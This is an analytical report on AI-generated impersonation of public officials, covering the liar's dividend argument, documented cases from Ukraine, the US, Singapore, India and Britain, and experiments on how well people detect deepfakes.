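# Deepfake impersonation of officials and public trust in genuine statements

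## What it means to impersonate an official, and the argument that this erodes trust

A deepfake is an audio recording, video or image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word dates from late 2017, when a user of the discussion site Reddit posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped onto the performers. Within months people were using similar tools to imitate politicians, and today anyone can make a leader or official appear to say almost anything. Lawmakers and scholars worry that the public may believe the fakes, and that it may also stop trusting genuine recordings, the officials who speak in them and the journalists who report them. The argument for the second worry has more steps, so it could fail at more points.

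### What counts as impersonation

Synthetic impersonation is the use of a deepfake, including a cloned voice in a live call, to pass as a real person without that person's consent. When the person holds public office, the listeners are victims as well. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) note in *Deep Fakes* that US laws against impersonating officials draw few free-speech objections, because a lie about who is speaking leaves listeners unable to judge the speech. In one of their scenarios, a forged video shows emergency officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles. Such a video would cause panic because of the office the speakers appear to hold, regardless of which officials it showed.

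Parody is not impersonation, because a satirist who puts absurd words in a prime minister's mouth is not trying to pass as the prime minister, but the boundary depends on the audience. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, allows satire a lighter labelling duty only where viewers can clearly see that it is satire. In the Commission's reading, a clip can be a deepfake even if its maker never meant to deceive, and it can be enough that part of the foreseeable audience would take it for real. An image can also become deceptive through the way people share it. In 2018 a doctored image showed Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting in Florida, tearing up the US Constitution; in the original she tore up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron remark that the image might have passed as political art if people had not circulated it as a true photograph.

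Impersonation differs from the synthetic media that officials publish of themselves, such as an avatar that delivers a minister's speech in a language the minister does not speak, because the impersonated official has not consented. The EU's AI Act instead defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission's examples include a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating the staff. A ministry's avatar of its own minister would seem to fit this definition too, and so to need a label, although nobody has been impersonated. On its question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission says the Act does not cover a private person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media.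 A count of deepfakes in the legal sense therefore does not measure how many impersonations there are.

Much deception needs no AI. A cheapfake is a misleading recording made by ordinary editing, slowing or false captioning. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, and they also apply it to lookalikes and old footage presented as new. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives the example of a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that was slowed to make her seem drunk. Software that looks for traces of AI would find none in such a clip.

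Editing at the other end of the range deceives nobody about anything important. In this report, a genuine recording is a recording of something that really happened, which nobody has altered in a way that changes its meaning. The Commission likewise considers noise reduction and colour correction generally too minor to produce a deepfake. Phone cameras make this distinction harder to draw. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) cites Samsung phones that replace the user's picture of the moon with an improved one, and a Google feature that swaps faces in a group photo so that everyone is smiling.

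### How people make the fakes

Face swapping lays one person's face over another's in existing footage. To put an official's face on an actor, the classic method uses a neural network called an encoder, trained to compress pictures of both people into a short code for pose and expression. A separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the code. Running the actor's code through the official's decoder produces the official's face with the actor's expression. Many systems added a second network, the discriminator, which scores each result as real or artificial, and training against those scores makes the output more realistic. A New York Times reporter who tried the method in 2018 used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, but later apps needed only one photograph.

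Lip synchronisation takes genuine footage of the target and changes only the mouth to match a different soundtrack, so the room, flag and gestures are real. Researchers at the University of Washington demonstrated it on Barack Obama in 2017, training their model on plentiful footage of him.

Voice cloning once required a large set of recordings, which software cut up and rearranged. Newer systems learn speech in general from many speakers, and by 2020 they needed only a few seconds of the target's speech to copy the sound of the voice. The user then types the words, or speaks them during a call while the software converts the voice.

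In full video generation, the user describes the scene in writing, usually adding a photograph or short clip to show what the person looks like, and the model gradually turns random noise into video that matches. This method needs no footage of a similar scene.

Chesney and Citron predicted in their December 2018 essay *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* that access to recordings of the target would soon be the only practical constraint on making a deepfake. This was hardly a constraint for senior officials even then, since they regularly speak in public.

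### Fakes for everyone and fakes for one person

A published fake is meant to sway public opinion, and it also reaches people who can check it. The official can deny it, and reporters can look for the original footage. In the González case, the real image had already circulated widely, which made the forgery easy to expose.

A fake call or message to one person is usually an attempt to get money, information or access to an account. Nobody else hears it, and the recipient has little besides a familiar voice to judge it by. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials, and that many of the messages went to current or former officials and their contacts. By December it listed officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations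 of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

The FBI advised anyone who receives a message that appears to come from an official to "not assume it is authentic". This is sensible, but it applies equally to genuine messages. Targeted impersonation can therefore spread doubt even when the public never hears the fake.

### Chesney and Citron's argument

The claim that deepfakes erode trust goes back largely to Chesney and Citron. They gave two reasons for it in *Deepfakes*, a February post on the national security site Lawfare (Chesney and Citron, 2018). Fakes add an especially dangerous kind of falsehood to public debate. More subtly, awareness of fakes gives people an excuse to dismiss true facts that they find uncomfortable. In July 2018 they posted a draft of a long law review article, which was published in 2019, and their December essay in *Foreign Affairs* brought the argument to more readers.

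Chesney and Citron argue that the ability to make deepfakes will reach everyone, because it depends on know-how that researchers publish and hobbyists package into apps, rather than on a scarce material like plutonium that governments can control. They also argue that people will spread the fakes, because people pass on what others seem to believe, notice negative and novel stories more than dull ones, and use social media feeds that show them what they already agree with. They had data for this second point: a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter had found falsehoods 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than accurate news. The study covered ordinary false stories, not deepfakes.

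The argument also applies to institutions. A forged video of FBI agents plotting to abuse their powers would do the most harm among people who already suspected the FBI of it. News organisations, afraid of publishing a forgery or being deliberately deceived, would hesitate to publish real footage.

The last and most original step in the argument is that a person caught in wrongdoing by a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. They pointed out that the claim becomes more plausible as the public learns about deepfakes, so warnings about fakes also help liars. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay gives the example of the 2005 tape on which Donald Trump boasts of groping women, which he could have disputed far more easily if deepfakes had been common in 2016. They concluded that if citizens come to treat truth as a matter of opinion, power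 passes to whoever has the most prominent opinions, which suits authoritarian leaders.

Chesney and Citron did not expect technology to solve the problem. They thought detection would lag behind forgery. They also thought digital stamps that record a file's origin would work only if nearly every camera applied them and the big platforms required them, and that neither was likely.

Most of this argument was a forecast. In 2018 there were few political deepfakes to study, so it relied on imagined scenarios and on earlier operations that used other methods, such as the theft and alteration of documents from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. Others questioned how large or new the threat was. *Deepfakes Primer and Forecast*, from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre on strategic communications, judged the danger real but narrower than often portrayed, and warned that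 it could distract from deeper causes of disinformation. Paris and Donovan saw no new threat to democracy, since recordings have always needed people with authority to vouch for them. Neither objection rules out the mechanism itself, and only evidence can settle whether it operates.

### The argument as six claims

Six separate claims make up the argument, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

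1. Fakes of officials are common. Support would come from counts that apply one definition throughout and, better, from measures of how many people meet such fakes in an ordinary week. News reports favour striking public cases and miss phone calls that one person heard.
2. People cannot reliably tell the fakes from genuine recordings. A fair test mixes the two. Someone who calls every clip fake will catch all the fakes but will also misjudge every genuine recording, and each such misjudgement is a false alarm. Only a mixed test separates discernment, the ability to tell genuine from fake, from general suspicion, a readiness to call anything fake.
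3. Doubt therefore spreads to genuine recordings. Researchers would have to show that false alarms become more frequent among people who have seen fakes, or heard warnings about them, than among comparable people who have not.
4. Some people exploit that doubt. This takes documented cases in which someone called a recording fake and independent examination showed it to be genuine, together with evidence that the denial paid off in votes, support or a lighter penalty. Without the pay-off, the cases show only that people try.
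5. Trust in the press and in government falls. A downward line in opinion polls is not enough, because Chesney and Citron themselves described distrust of traditional news as already mounting. The evidence has to tie some part of the fall to deepfakes.
6. Authentication, meaning proof that a recording comes from its stated source and that nobody has tampered with it, can limit the damage. The proof must reach the audience and raise belief in genuine recordings, without making people reject the many genuine recordings that lack it.

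These claims do not all depend on one another. Doubt could spread even if fakes were rare since, according to Chesney and Citron, people need only have heard of them. Trust in government could also fall without people doubting genuine recordings, if they believed a forged video of a minister taking a bribe. Remedies can conflict too, because greater scepticism would protect people from that forgery but make them more likely to dismiss a genuine video of a bribe.

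### How to read a survey experiment

Much of the evidence on belief and doubt comes from randomised survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, show each group something different and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to what they saw.

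*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as fake news or a deepfake, while comparison groups saw an apology, a plain denial or no response. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards, and reported where they departed from the plan.

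Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. Suppose the comparison group rates its trust in the news at 50 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with an SD of 25, and the group that saw a deepfake averages 45. The effect is (45 − 50) / 25 = −0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the deepfake group trusts the news about as much as someone at the 42nd percentile of the comparison group. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.2 SD is ten percentage points. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large, though a small effect on millions of voters can matter a good deal.

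A finding of "no effect" from a study with 500 people in each of two groups doesn't rule out a modest effect, because chance alone can easily move the difference between the groups by 0.12 SD in either direction. With 3,000 people in each group, that margin shrinks to about 0.05 SD.

Experiments have some limits that a larger sample doesn't fix. They usually measure the effect of one exposure, minutes later, on participants who are paid to pay attention. Participants may give answers that favor their party instead of reporting what they believe. Almost everyone in the comparison group has also already heard of deepfakes, so the experiments measure the effect of one more reminder and miss any effect of years of headlines.

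### Trust in what

What the survey asks about also matters, because a person can trust or distrust a message, a speaker, a medium or an institution. Trusting a message means believing that the minister said the words, which is different from believing that they are true. Trusting a speaker means expecting the minister to be honest. Trusting a medium means being ready to accept video, or a voice on the telephone, as evidence. Trusting an institution means having confidence in the ministry, the broadcaster or the government as a whole.

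A deepfake can lower some kinds of trust and raise others. A viewer who learns that a clip of the health minister is forged may reject the clip, sympathise with the minister, stop relying on videos sent by messaging app and turn to the public broadcaster to find out what the minister actually said. Schiff and colleagues measured support for a politician facing a scandal, belief in the scandal and trust in the media as separate outcomes. They found that false claims of fake news could raise support for the politician without lowering trust in the media.

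Chesney and Citron recommended some loss of trust in the medium, since they wanted citizens to stop taking audio and video at face value. A survey in which people say they trust online video less is therefore weak evidence that they trust the press or the government less. Trust in an official is also especially easy to confuse with trust in the institution. A forged statement attributed to a central bank governor might hurt the governor's reputation but leave confidence in the bank intact, or it might lead people to doubt the bank's announcements whoever delivers them.

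## How often officials are impersonated and what the fakes are for

The first claim in the argument is that fakes of officials are common. Published fakes are discovered far more often than private ones, so the known cases are a fair guide to the fakes' purposes but a much poorer guide to their number.

### War

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers altered the news ticker on the television channel Ukraine 24 to show fake messages from President Volodymyr Zelensky. The messages urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv. The same day, hackers placed a video of about a minute on a Ukrainian news website, in which an imitation of Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender (Michigan Public, 2022). *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traced one copy to a pro-Kremlin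 channel on the messaging app Telegram. According to its metadata, the file was created only two hours before the channel posted it. Users of the Russian social network VKontakte then spread it further. According to Maldita's *Hahaganda* (2026), researchers considered the video the first deepfake used in an armed conflict.

The video failed quickly. Zelensky filmed a short reply that called the messages a childish provocation, and Ukrainians mocked the poor picture and sound. Ukraine's military intelligence agency had warned the public about such fakes earlier that month. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". Some commenters in Russia did not believe the denial and guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation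 in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how pro-Kremlin channels soon admitted that the video was fake but boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender. The channels had good reason to exaggerate, so their boast is weak evidence that any troops surrendered because of it.

Later fakes made less drastic claims. In November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources released three videos in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, appeared to blame Zelensky for killing the general's aide. DFRLab noted awkward gestures and facial expressions but judged the videos clearly more advanced than the 2022 fake. Another video showed Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, announcing that only families with men in the armed forces would get heating. According to *Russian fake news*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, it circulated on Telegram, Facebook, X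 and Instagram. These claims are easier to believe than a sudden surrender, and they play on grievances that some viewers may already hold.

Language sometimes exposed the fakes. In a fake of the official Rostyslav Shurma, who seemed to recommend peace on Russia's terms, the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media found Russian phrases mixed into the Ukrainian sentences and a face out of sync with the voice. In another fake, which spread through a Turkish outlet, two of Ukraine's most senior officials seemed to discuss kickbacks for a US senator, but Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* noted that the conversation was in Russian.

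In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Ordinary legislators are useful targets because few viewers know their voices well and a call for talks from one member of parliament isn't absurd. gen-ai.news suggests that even partial belief in the fakes could make people doubt the lawmakers' later genuine statements. That is a guess, because a view count doesn't show who watched or what they believed.

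Deepfakes are only one tool in these campaigns. By December 2025 NewsGuard had debunked 400 false Russian claims about the war, a total that covers false claims of every kind, not only deepfakes. Maitland and Lee (2025), writing for NewsGuard, named Storm-1516 as the most prolific of Russia's influence operations. It combines deepfake videos with AI-enabled websites and inauthentic accounts on X.

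### Elections

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had not made the call. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

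The call became public within a day because recipients contacted Sullivan and reporters obtained a recording. Investigators traced it to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips. The Phillips campaign said it had known nothing about the call. A New Orleans magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the audio. Kramer admitted commissioning it and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

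The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, not for cloning the voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its part of the case. The FCC also ruled that the existing law against robocalls covers AI voices. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, since the national party had not approved it, and that Biden, who was not on the ballot, was not a candidate. Biden won anyway through write-in votes, and nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call.

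This case does not show how AI is typically used in elections. In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a review of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

### Fraud

One elaborate impersonation of a head of government was aimed at a single person. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a man who received a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the secretary to Singapore's cabinet, inviting him to a private meeting. On the Zoom call he saw fake versions of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the minister Indranee Rajah and several foreign dignitaries, who seemed to be discussing funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. The fake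 Wong thanked him for attending, a fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). The number of fake officials probably made the call more convincing, since each seemed to vouch for the others.

Other fraudsters use officials' faces to reach many people at once. On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government agency, warned of Facebook and Instagram advertisements with deepfakes of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and the chief ministers of Indian states. Its analysts had detected a rise in such fraud. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026), the advertisements promised money from invented welfare schemes, and victims paid the fraudsters through UPI, India's instant payment system. The agency advised people to look up a scheme on an official government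 website before responding, a check that can confirm real schemes as well as expose invented ones.

### Deceiving other officials

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name Marco.Rubio@state.gov. Posing as the US secretary of state, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voice messages for at least two of them. The State Department told its diplomats about the attempts in a cable on 3 July, which the press reported a few days later. Officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful, and thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. The department did not publicly identify the culprit.

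An earlier attempt used live video. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with a man posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The face and voice were convincing, but Cardin became suspicious when the man pressed him with politically charged questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call. DFRLab also reports a Zoom call with a fake Petro Poroshenko, Ukraine's former president.

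The FBI's warnings suggest that these were not isolated attempts. Its first warning, in May 2025, described a campaign that began that April. In December the FBI dated the activity back to 2023 and said the people impersonated included members of Congress, cabinet officials, White House staff and senior state officials. The impostors usually start with a text or voice message and soon suggest moving to an encrypted app. They then ask for a login code, a copy of a passport, a money transfer or an introduction to somebody else. An introduction is useful to them because the next target hears from someone they already know.

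The FBI did not publish the number of cases, so the warnings show that the practice is persistent but not how common it is. The later warning gives an earlier starting date, which shows how long such a campaign can run before the public learns of it.

### Invented rules in Britain

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) covers 112 fact-checks mentioning possible use of AI that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 58 concerned content that misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or thought, and 21 concerned Keir Starmer, then prime minister.

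In 30 of the 112 cases, the fake claimed that the government would restrict personal freedom or impose new charges or fines at a time when people were worried about the cost of living. The made-up rules included a £750 fine for using the heating after 9pm, a limit of two flights a year and AI scanners on every phone.

The makers usually laid a voice that sounded like Starmer's over slides or muted footage, then reused the template for the next invented rule. Such a video has no lip movements to examine. Fact-checkers can often find the original footage behind a lip-synchronised fake and compare the two, but a voice alone may leave even experts unsure. Full Fact sometimes could not tell whether a voice came from software or a skilled impressionist.

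Full Fact stated unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 cases and was nearly certain about another 13. In the remaining 66, it used weaker wording or did not assess how likely AI was, so some of those could be impersonations but not deepfakes.

The makers' motives varied as well. Some accounts that shared the fakes appeared to support the Reform UK party, and others openly presented themselves as satire. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think some of the hidden accounts probably posted partisan material to earn money from social media. People with no interest in British politics would then have a reason to fake a British prime minister, if anger at him attracted viewers.

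Reach and political importance did not go together. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced his defection to Reform UK received only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views each. The most-viewed items the researchers mention were pictures of a protest in Turkey (more than 11 million views), the shooting of a protester in Minneapolis (more than 9 million) and the dead sex offender Jeffrey Epstein supposedly alive in Israel (more than 6 million). None of these pictures attributed a made-up statement to an official.

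Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also assessed whether each of the 112 items could do specific harm. They concluded that 66 had little or no potential to do so, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim.

### What the counts leave out

Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 percent of Full Fact's fact-checks in the study period, up from 8 percent a year earlier. That 24 percent was 112 checks, which implies a total of about 470, so the 58 about misrepresented politicians were roughly one in eight of all its checks. The rise is steep, but it does not measure how much more AI content people see, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or widespread. Many of the claims Full Fact checks come from posts that Facebook and Instagram users flag through a Meta programme. Fact-checkers also often drop inconclusive investigations, so the figures probably miss some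 cloned voices.

Better detection tools could also raise the count, even if the number of fakes stayed the same. In 13 of the British cases, the item carried a watermark, a hidden signal from the AI tool that made it, which fact-checkers could detect only with Google's SynthID software. Without it, some of these items might have been suspected but not confirmed as fakes.

Meta gave a far lower figure for the 2024 elections, saying that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers rated on its apps. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number. Its figure also covers many countries and an earlier year, so it does not directly contradict Full Fact's. Together, the figures suggest that AI fakes were rare among the falsehoods fact-checkers examined in 2024 and had become a substantial minority in Britain by early 2026.

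Older methods of deception are still in use. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) gathered 1,361 fact-checks by 32 European organisations in June 2026. That month's false stories included a claim that Zelensky had died in a Russian raid, AI images of women at the football World Cup, and a cheapfake in which people passed off footage of football fans in Poland as protests in Albania.

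Incident databases have a different weakness, because they usually start from news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify press reports. Its entry *AI-Driven Deepfake Disinformation Targets Ukraine* (2025) treats a whole surge of deepfakes and false stories about Zelensky as one incident. Adding up such entries would count news events rather than fakes, and would make countries with few reporters look safer than they are. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, compiled by US academics, also includes cheapfakes, so its total is not a count of deepfakes alone.

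Commercial trackers are useful mainly for finding cases. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* features a hoax of the month, an AI-altered video of Donald Trump stumbling that spread in ten countries. The video is worth looking into, but picking one striking example each month doesn't measure how often such fakes appear.

Private impersonation is the largest gap in the data, because some victims never discover the fraud and others are too embarrassed to report it. An official fooled by a fake colleague may also have to keep it secret. The FBI's complaint centre received about 17,000 reports of government impersonation in 2024, with losses of about $400 million. These totals cover all such fraud, including by criminals who pose as tax inspectors or police officers by email or in an ordinary voice. Government impersonation was therefore already a large business, but the figures don't measure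 how much of it uses AI.

None of these figures measures how many people come across a fake official in an ordinary week. Surveys can't easily measure this either, because people who were fooled don't know it. The British data allow a rough estimate. The 112 items together had tens of millions of recorded views, which the researchers consider an underestimate. Even 100 million views, all of them in Britain, would be about 1.5 per resident over fifteen months, and only about half of the items misrepresented politicians.

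Fakes of officials that fact-checkers caught were therefore probably a tiny part of the political media the average person saw. But exposure probably varied widely, since the same few leaders appear repeatedly in the fakes and social media feeds tend to show people more of what they have already watched. Someone who regularly viewed angry videos about Starmer on Facebook could have heard his cloned voice many times, while someone who watched the evening news might never have heard it.

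## Whether people believe the fakes and whether the official is harmed

Even if most people rarely see a fake official, each fake can do harm if its viewers believe it. Researchers have measured whether viewers think the official really said the words, whether they think worse of the official, and whether they would vote differently. A fake can have one of these effects without the others. In several experiments, a fake damaged a politician's reputation even though viewers found the video hard to believe.

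### Believing an invented scandal

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger describe two experiments they ran in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. They made their own deepfakes with help from industry partners and a professional actor. Participants first scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, in the form of a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra.

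The AI video deceived 42 percent of its viewers, the audio clip 44 percent and the false written story 42 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 950 people, and chance could easily move the difference between two groups by four or five percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for video but not a small one.

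The same participants then looked for deepfakes among eight news videos, and their success depended heavily on the content. Only 21 percent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan during a debate, while 89 percent recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. Viewers seem to have considered whether the event was likely as well as whether the picture looked right. That may help explain why the fake video of Zelensky surrendering failed so quickly.

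### Spotting fakes of two presidents

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, studied which clues help people spot a fake. They recruited 2,215 people for five experiments, which mostly used speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Some speeches were genuine, and the others were lip-synchronised fakes.

In one experiment, 501 people judged whether presidential speeches were real or fake. They knew that half were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They were right 57 percent of the time with only a transcript, 64 percent with silent video, 81 percent with audio alone and 86 percent with video and sound. They relied more on how the president spoke than on what he said, so they judged more accurately when they could see and hear him.

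A later experiment used better fakes, made with the leading software of 2023. Some had an actor's voice, and others had a synthetic copy of the president's voice. A new group of 302 people, who did not know how many fakes to expect, caught 83 percent of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72 percent of those with a synthetic voice.

In the last experiment, the 200 participants did not know that the study was about fakes and were asked only what came to mind after each clip. They expressed suspicion about 32.4 percent of the fake videos and 6 percent of the genuine ones. For audio without pictures, the figures were 13.0 percent and 8.6 percent, so unprompted listeners rarely suspected a synthetic voice. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire and the slides with a voice like Keir Starmer's reached people under similar conditions, without video of the speaker or a prompt to look for fakes.

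### Newer generators

Groh and colleagues' fakes changed the mouth in existing footage, whereas the latest generators create the entire scene. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Viewers caught 52.6 percent of these fakes, compared with 74.5 percent and 69.8 percent in two other recent collections. Since viewers recognised genuine clips about equally well in all three collections, the lower rate probably reflects better fakes rather than less suspicious viewers.

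The viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study had some ability to tell fakes from genuine clips, even though the clips lasted five seconds and had no sound. They caught 52.6 percent of the fakes and mistook 24 percent of the genuine clips for fakes. Someone who called 24 percent of all clips fake at random would have caught only 24 percent of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues call 52.6 percent close to chance, but this understates how well the viewers did.

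People detected fewer fakes in other recent experiments. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips of historical scenes, film scenes and landscapes to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production. Participants identified 43 percent of the clips that Google's Veo 3 model had generated from written descriptions, but also called 36 percent of the genuine footage fake. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers recognised only 40.7 percent of the crisis scenes generated with Seedance 2.0. Neither experiment used fakes of officials. Experts have trouble too. Hany Farid, a professor who built tools for detecting deepfakes, says the fakes have become good enough to evade them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

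The lowest detection figure comes from a Utah Valley University experiment with 632 Americans, which Amacher, Banner and colleagues reported in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* in June 2026. Each participant watched one video, real or AI-generated, that argued for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. The researchers did not mention deepfakes until participants had watched the video and given their opinions, and then asked whether it was real. Of those who had seen an AI video, only 16.4 percent identified it as a deepfake, and 58.7 percent thought it was real. The share who identified the deepfake was between 15 and 19 percent among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

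Participants were right far more often about the real videos, but only because most of them took any video to be real. Across both kinds, 56.5 percent of all answers were "real" and 19.3 percent were "deepfake". If about half of the participants saw a real video, roughly 54 percent of that half must have called it real, slightly less than the share who said so of the AI videos. Roughly 22 percent must have called it a deepfake, slightly more than the share who correctly identified the AI videos. The participants therefore showed no ability to tell real videos from fakes. But they were judging strangers whose faces and voices they didn't know, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would recognise a fake president.

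The following figures show how much the answer depends on the test.

| Experiment | Fakes | What viewers knew | Fakes called fake | Genuine clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, 501 people | Biden and Trump, early versions | Half were fake | 87% | 15% |
| Groh and colleagues, 302 people | Biden and Trump, synthetic voices | Some might be fake | 72% | 14% |
| Groh and colleagues, 200 people | Biden and Trump, synthetic voices | Nothing about fakes | 32% | 6% |
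| Shykula and colleagues | Single speakers, no sound | Some might be fake | 53% | 24% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 scenes, no sound | Some might be fake | 43% | 36% |
| Amacher and colleagues | Unknown speakers on a ballot measure | Nothing until after the video | 16% | About 22% (calculated) |

Realism explains part of the variation. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, replaced the face or voice of a presenter in an educational video and found that the flaws of the 2023 software made the message less credible. As such flaws disappear, viewers lose a reason for doubt. People also find more fakes when they are looking for them. Participants caught 72 percent of the synthetic-voice videos of Biden and Trump when asked about fakes, but spontaneously suspected only 32 percent.

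The answer options also affect the figures. Amacher and colleagues let participants answer "unsure", which about a quarter did, so their 16.4 percent is not comparable with the 50 percent expected from guessing in a test with two options. Sound probably matters too. It was the most useful clue in the experiments with Biden and Trump, but many newer tests leave it out. Viewers who can hear a familiar leader might do better than the newer figures suggest, unless the cloned voice is as convincing as the picture.

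The early figures of 86 or 87 percent therefore no longer reflect how well people can detect fakes. They come from attentive viewers who watched older lip-synchronised fakes of two of the most familiar men in America. None of the newer tests asked people to judge a leader they knew well with the sound on, so there is no precise replacement. The current figure would almost certainly be lower, and lower still for someone scrolling through a feed without thinking about fakes.

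### Thinking worse of the official

Barari and colleagues also asked how participants felt about Warren. The deepfake worsened attitudes towards her only slightly more than the fake audio or the written story did, and the differences were too small to separate from chance. An ordinary attack advertisement did about as much damage. People aged 65 or over reacted more strongly to the fakes than younger people, although they were just as good at detecting them.

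Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a larger gap between video and text. The 2,085 participants saw fakes that implicated an innocent, fictitious politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos damaged participants' attitudes and feelings toward the politician and their willingness to vote for them, but text alone did not. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes. In both experiments, AI added little to older methods of deception, but the results differ on whether video is worse than text. The choice of target may explain this difference. Americans already had opinions about Warren that one more fake could not change much, whereas viewers had no other information about the invented politician, so a video may have made a stronger first impression.

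A fake can also cause harm without being credible. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, tested this with 802 Austrians in spring 2023, using a genuine interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about Christian values. One group saw the interview with an accurate caption, and another saw it with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third group saw a cheapfake that added her words from other interviews, and a fourth saw a deepfake in which an impersonator's voice said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

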